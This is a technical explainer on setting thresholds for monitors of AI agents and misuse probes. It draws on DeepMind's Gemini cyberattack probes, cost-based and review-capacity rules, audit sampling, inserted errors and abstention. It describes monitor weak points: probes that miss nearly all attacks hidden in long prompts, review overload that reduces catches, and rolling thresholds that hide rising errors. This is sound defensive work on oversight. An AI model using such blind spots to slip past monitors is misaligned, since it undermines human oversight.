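Google DeepMind uses labelled data to set its thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini. The researchers chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One percentage point of false alarms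 on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

The validation data contained only short prompts, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how five kinds of probe performed on both.

| How the probe combines its scores for a prompt | False alarms on ordinary prompts, short / long | Missed attacks, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% / 0.5% | 14% / 99% |
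| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3% / 0.0% | 10% / 88% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% / 13.6% | 11% / 2% |
| Sum of the highest values of 20 scores | 1.1% / 82.1% | 10% / 0% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 0.7% / 1.2% | 9% / 3% |

All five work reasonably well on short prompts. On long prompts, averaging over the whole prompt hides a short harmful request, while taking the highest value can greatly increase false alarms because every token is another chance to exceed the threshold. The probe in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, largely avoids both problems. With a single threshold, however, it falsely flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations on the subject. These rates are from test sets, so the flag rate on live traffic depends on how common each kind of prompt is.

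Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because too many attacks got through. For the selected kind of probe, this change cut missed short attacks from 17% to 9% but raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The weighted error rose from 0.88% to 2.64% even though the probe missed fewer short attacks, so weighted errors are only comparable between monitors that use the same weights.

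## Choosing a threshold by cost, review capacity and spot checks

Google's weights for false alarms and missed attacks turn a judgement about the cost of each into a threshold, but the calculation needs labelled attacks. Without labels, operators can still work out how the lowest-cost threshold depends on what they don't know. They can also set the threshold by how many alarms people have time to review, then label a few runs to check the result.

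### The least-cost rule

Suppose a false alarm costs c_FA, and missing an error costs c_M more than catching it. For a run with score s, staying silent has an expected cost of P(error | s) × c_M, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of P(normal | s) × c_FA. The alarm is worthwhile if the first cost is higher. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities is π f₁(s) / ((1 − π) f₀(s)), where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of scores for errors and normal runs. The least-cost rule is therefore to raise an alarm when

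f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (c_FA × (1 − π)) / (c_M × π)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, expresses the same rule as a threshold on the probability that an item is an error, which here is c_FA / (c_FA + c_M). If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a run with a 1% chance of being an error is worth flagging. Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. Suppose a review costs €5 whether or not the alarm is real, and an undetected error costs €500. Catching the error saves €495 after the review cost, so c_M is €495 and the probability threshold is 5/500, or 1%.

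Operators can estimate f₀ from the calibration set and have to judge the costs themselves, but they know neither f₁ nor π. With a cost ratio of 100, the likelihood ratio must exceed 1.99 if π is 0.5%, 0.99 if it is 1% and 0.19 if it is 5%. They can eliminate f₁ by using the density of all traffic, f = (1 − π)f₀ + πf₁. The rule then becomes

f(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − π) × (1 + c_FA / c_M)

This leaves only π unknown, but the choice of threshold can still depend heavily on it. In the earlier example with low, middle and high scores, the same traffic was consistent with an error proportion of 1% or 5%. If it is 1%, the chance that a run is an error is 0% for low scores, 5% for middle scores and 34% for high scores. If it is 5%, those chances are 4%, 9% and 37%. The table shows which runs the least-cost rule would flag.

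| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if the chance of an error exceeds | If π = 1% | If π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | none |
| 5 | 17% | high (1,500 a day) | high (1,500 a day) |
| 15 | 6% | high (1,500 a day) | middle and high (10,900 a day) |
| 100 | 1% | middle and high (10,900 a day) | all (100,000 a day) |

The operators don't need to know π if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, but if it is 100 times as bad, π determines whether people should review 11% of runs or all of them.

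Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated how the best setting changes with the share of sessions that are intrusions, for a detector whose recall and false-positive rates are already known. Their figures resemble those of a network intrusion detector in a labelled test from 1998. They assumed that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The cheapest policy is then to ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% are. In the 1998 test, 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusion attempts. At that rate, the best setting had a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.015%.

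*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging classifiers over a range of thresholds and base rates instead of at a single threshold. Operators can likewise calculate the lowest-cost threshold for several plausible values of the base rate, π. If these thresholds differ a lot, a better estimate of π is worth getting.

### The capacity rule

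Some operators can't estimate the cost of a missed error but know how many runs they can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that people usually choose α by review capacity rather than by a precision target. It cites an earlier study in which people could review only 2% of an AI agent's runs.

Suppose the service can review 200 runs a day. False alarms can't exceed 200 among roughly 99,000 normal runs, so the false-alarm rate α can be at most about 0.2%. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 1,497 independent calibration runs, with the threshold set at the highest score among them.

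Even at this limit, reviewing false alarms would leave no time for real ones. The misuse benchmark treats a limit on false alarms as equivalent to a limit on all alarms, because misuse is rare and most flagged traffic is harmless. This approximation is poor for a service where a third of alarms are real. Suppose the scores of normal runs and errors follow bell curves 2.35 standard deviations apart, which gives the example's recall of 51% at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.2% false-positive rate, the service would get about 200 false alarms and 300 real ones. To stay within 200 reviews, it would need a threshold that gives about 40 false alarms and 160 real ones, with a recall of 16%.

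Operators can find this threshold without knowing π or having any normal data by taking the 200th-highest score from the previous day's traffic. But this rule doesn't account for the cost of the 840 errors it misses, and recalculating the threshold every day hides a rise in errors.

Review results can show whether more review capacity would be worthwhile. If reviewers find many errors among the lowest-scoring alarms, the runs just below the threshold are probably worth reviewing too. Under the bell curves above, for example, a run at the threshold has a 63% chance of being an error.

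More alarms may also make reviewers less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates this for monitors that decide which agent actions need human approval. In the simulation, reviewers miss more dangerous actions as their workload grows. Under such a model, a lower threshold can mean that people catch fewer errors. The study used 125 hand-labelled actions and didn't test human fatigue, so it gives no reliable figure for how many alarms are too many.

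Tied scores can also make a review budget impossible to meet. If 3% of normal runs share the highest rating, as in the earlier example, the service gets either no alarms or about 3,000 false ones a day, and it could review only a random sample of those.

### Labelling some of the alarms

Operators can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of alarms. If 34 of 100 sampled alarms are real errors, then about 510 of the day's 1,500 alarms are real errors. But with only 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 44%, or about 380 to 660 errors.

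The same labels give the false-positive rate on current traffic. About 990 alarms are false, and nearly all of the 100,000 runs are normal, so the rate is close to 1.0% whether π is 1% or 5%. With sampling error, it is between about 0.85% and 1.1%. This range is narrower than the 0.5% to 1.6% from 1,000 calibration runs, and it doesn't depend on normal traffic having stayed the same.

### Labelling runs that raised no alarm

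Even checking every alarm doesn't reveal how many errors the detector misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from labour economics, in which a language model labelled job postings. About 95% of the postings the model flagged were correct, but the effect estimated from its labels was still nearly 40% too small. Based on the first 350 postings checked, misses accounted for 91% of the bias, so further checks should be drawn from the unflagged postings.

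Suppose the operators check 300 random unflagged runs and find no errors. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among unflagged runs is about 3/300, or 1%, so up to 985 of the 98,500 unflagged runs could be errors. With 510 errors among the alarms, recall is between 34% and 100%. If only 380 of the alarms are real, the lower end falls to 28%.

If the detector misses 490 errors a day, a random sample of 300 unflagged runs contains 1.5 errors on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. Two errors in the sample would suggest a recall of 44%, but the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 86%, even counting only the uncertainty in the number of missed errors. To show that recall is at least 80%, the operators would need to check about 2,300 unflagged runs without finding an error.

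Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the number of labels that random sampling from all traffic requires. For a standard error of w, it is about

recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × π)

If recall is 51% and the error rate π is 1%, estimating recall with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 10,000 labels. If errors are ten times rarer, it takes about 100,000.

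Mistakes in the labels matter most when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers labels from a language model. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the others as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. If operators know the labeller's recall r and false-positive rate f, they can correct the measured share with

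true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

For example, if a labeller with r = 90% and f = 0.5% marks 1% of unflagged runs as errors, the corrected share is 0.56%. But f has to be estimated from checked labels, and a small mistake in f changes the result considerably.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If missed errors tend to score just below the threshold, checking more runs there finds more of them. The operators then have to weight each checked run by one divided by its probability of selection, to correct for the uneven sampling. The table applies this to the three-score example, in which only high scores raise an alarm.

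| Score | Unflagged runs | Runs checked | Weight of each checked run | Errors found | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 9,400 | 200 | 47 | 10 | 470 |
| Low | 89,100 | 100 | 891 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of 470 missed errors gives a recall of 510/980, or 52%. Without the weights, 10 errors in 300 checks would give an estimate of about 3,300 missed errors and a recall of 13%. If no low-scoring run is an error, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 150 missed errors, compared with 400 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 2,200 labels to be as precise.

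The disadvantage is that fewer checks cover the low scores. With no errors in 100 checks, the upper limit on that group's error rate is about 3%, or 2,700 errors. If errors were equally common at every score, the 300 weighted labels would estimate the overall error rate only as precisely as about 120 random ones.

Those 100 checks are still usually enough to distinguish between two explanations that no amount of unlabelled traffic could separate. If π were 5%, 4% of low-scoring runs would be errors, and the sample would contain at least one error 98% of the time.

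The usual formula for dividing the next batch of labels between groups gives each group a share proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. Assuming p = 0 for low scores would be a mistake, because they would then get no labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* uses the rule-of-three limit for p instead, which in the example would put nearly nine in ten of the next labels among the low scores.

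The estimated number of errors is unbiased if every run has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Estimated recall is a ratio of two estimates, so Marchant and Rubinstein can only show that it approaches the true value as the sample grows. *PinSieve* (2026), a system that decides which online content needs review, logs each item's chance of an audit and uses these chances to weight its estimate of the miss rate. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the example, a cap would undercount errors among low-scoring runs.

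*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) recommends Poisson sampling, in which a separate random draw determines whether each item is labelled. It reports that this is more accurate than ordinary importance sampling, which can draw the same item more than once.

Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the selection probabilities after each batch of labels. They tested it on seven datasets, using F1 as the main measure. On a dataset with 1,075 non-matching pairs of product records for every match, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured informative items. After 2,000 labels, the new method was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. The advantage was small where the two classes were closer in size. Most of these detectors had labelled training data, so scores from an unsupervised detector might be a worse guide to where the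 errors are.

### Choosing labels to improve the threshold

Labels can also be used to set the threshold directly. Label-Trim does this by removing confirmed errors from the calibration set, while *active learning* selects items for people to label and then picks the threshold that works best on those items.

Correia and colleagues tested four ways to choose which recordings to label from their simulated powertrain data: at random, those with the highest scores, those with scores closest to the current threshold, and their own method, DQS. DQS is designed to make the labelled recordings as varied as possible. It finds the unlabelled recording whose anomaly scores are most similar to those of a labelled one, then selects the recording that differs most from it for labelling. After each of five rounds, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on all recordings labelled so far. The table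 shows F1 on the test data after 28 days.

| Items to label | 1 label a round | 5 labels a round | 10 labels a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Highest scores | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Closest to the threshold | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DQS | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

All of these beat the label-free threshold, which had an F1 of 0.04, but none reached the best possible F1 of 0.68. Labelling items near the threshold was the worst strategy, perhaps because the first threshold was in the wrong place.

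The ranking of the other strategies is uncertain. DQS did worse with 50 correct labels than with 25, and its F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.57 when the researchers deliberately made 10% of the labels wrong. Both results are probably due to chance, and the standard deviations between runs were often 0.15 or more. With 30% of the labels wrong, the F1 of random selection fell to 0.21, compared with 0.55 for DQS and 0.47 for labelling the highest scores.

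Random selection would do much worse in the agent service, because when π is 1%, 50 random runs have a 61% chance of containing no errors. DQS might find more errors, but the operators couldn't use its labels to measure recall. Only its first choice is random, so there are no selection probabilities from which to calculate weights. The operators would still need a separate random audit.

Han and colleagues use labels to retrain the detector instead. This raised AUROC by an average of 12.39% across 28 combinations of detector and dataset. They still chose the threshold by best F1 on the evaluation data, so the study doesn't show how to set one in deployment. Operators also have to recalibrate the threshold after retraining, because the scores change.

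### Inserting artificial errors

Operators can avoid searching for rare errors by creating some. For example, they could take 200 successful runs, change each so that it fails, and count how many raise an alarm. If 102 do, recall on these artificial errors is 51%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't need π. If real errors are equally easy to detect, rearranging the earlier formula for recall even gives an estimate of π:

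π = (q − α) / (recall − α)

With a flag rate q of 1.5% and an α of 1%, this is 1%.

The estimate is misleading if the artificial errors are easier to detect than real ones. If the detector caught 80% of the artificial errors, the operators would calculate that π is 0.63% and that the detector misses about 130 errors a day, when it misses 490. Measuring the detection rate more precisely wouldn't help, because the artificial errors don't represent the real ones.

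Results from Naagarajan and Streif suggest that this risk is serious for agents. In about nine in ten of their failed runs, the agent stopped too early, so a test that inserted harmful actions would represent at most 11% of the failures. Making tools return errors would not be a good substitute either, because their activation score did much worse on runs without tool errors.

Artificial errors can also leave traces that real ones don't. The text score in the same study depended heavily on which model played the customer, and a detector might similarly respond to the style of the model that wrote the artificial errors. To check for this, operators can use the model that wrote the errors to make harmless changes to other successful runs. If those runs raise more alarms than unchanged ones, the detector is partly responding to the editing.

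None of these studies measures how closely recall on inserted errors matches recall on real ones, so inserted errors seem most useful for finding weaknesses. If a detector misses obvious errors, its threshold or scores need improving, but catching them is only weak evidence that it will catch subtle ones.

### Leaving borderline runs undecided

A detector can also abstain and leave borderline cases to a person. RejEx, the method in Perini and Davis's *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023), does this without labels, although it requires π as an input. It sets the threshold to flag that share of the training items. For each new score, it then estimates the probability that a threshold from a different training set of the same size would flag that score, and it abstains unless the probability is extremely close to 0 or 1.

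RejEx, which lets a detector abstain on some items, was tested with 12 detectors on 34 datasets. Each false alarm or miss had a cost of 1, and each abstention had a cost of π. The average cost was over 19% lower than without abstention, and the detectors abstained on 12.9% of items. RejEx's cost was only 0.6% higher than when labels were used to make the best choice of when to abstain.

However, RejEx measures whether a decision is stable, not whether it is correct. With 1,000 training runs and a π of 1%, its formula and default settings leave about the top 5% of runs undecided, or about 5,300 a day. These include every run above the threshold, so the detector never raises an alarm on its own. With 100,000 training runs, it would raise about 780 alarms a day and leave about 480 runs undecided. The undecided band shrinks because more training runs make the threshold more stable, even if errors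 and normal runs still overlap just as much.

If people review every alarm, abstaining on runs just below the threshold has the same effect as lowering it. Abstention is more useful when an alarm has an automatic consequence, such as stopping an agent. The service could then stop only the runs with the highest scores and send borderline ones to a reviewer.
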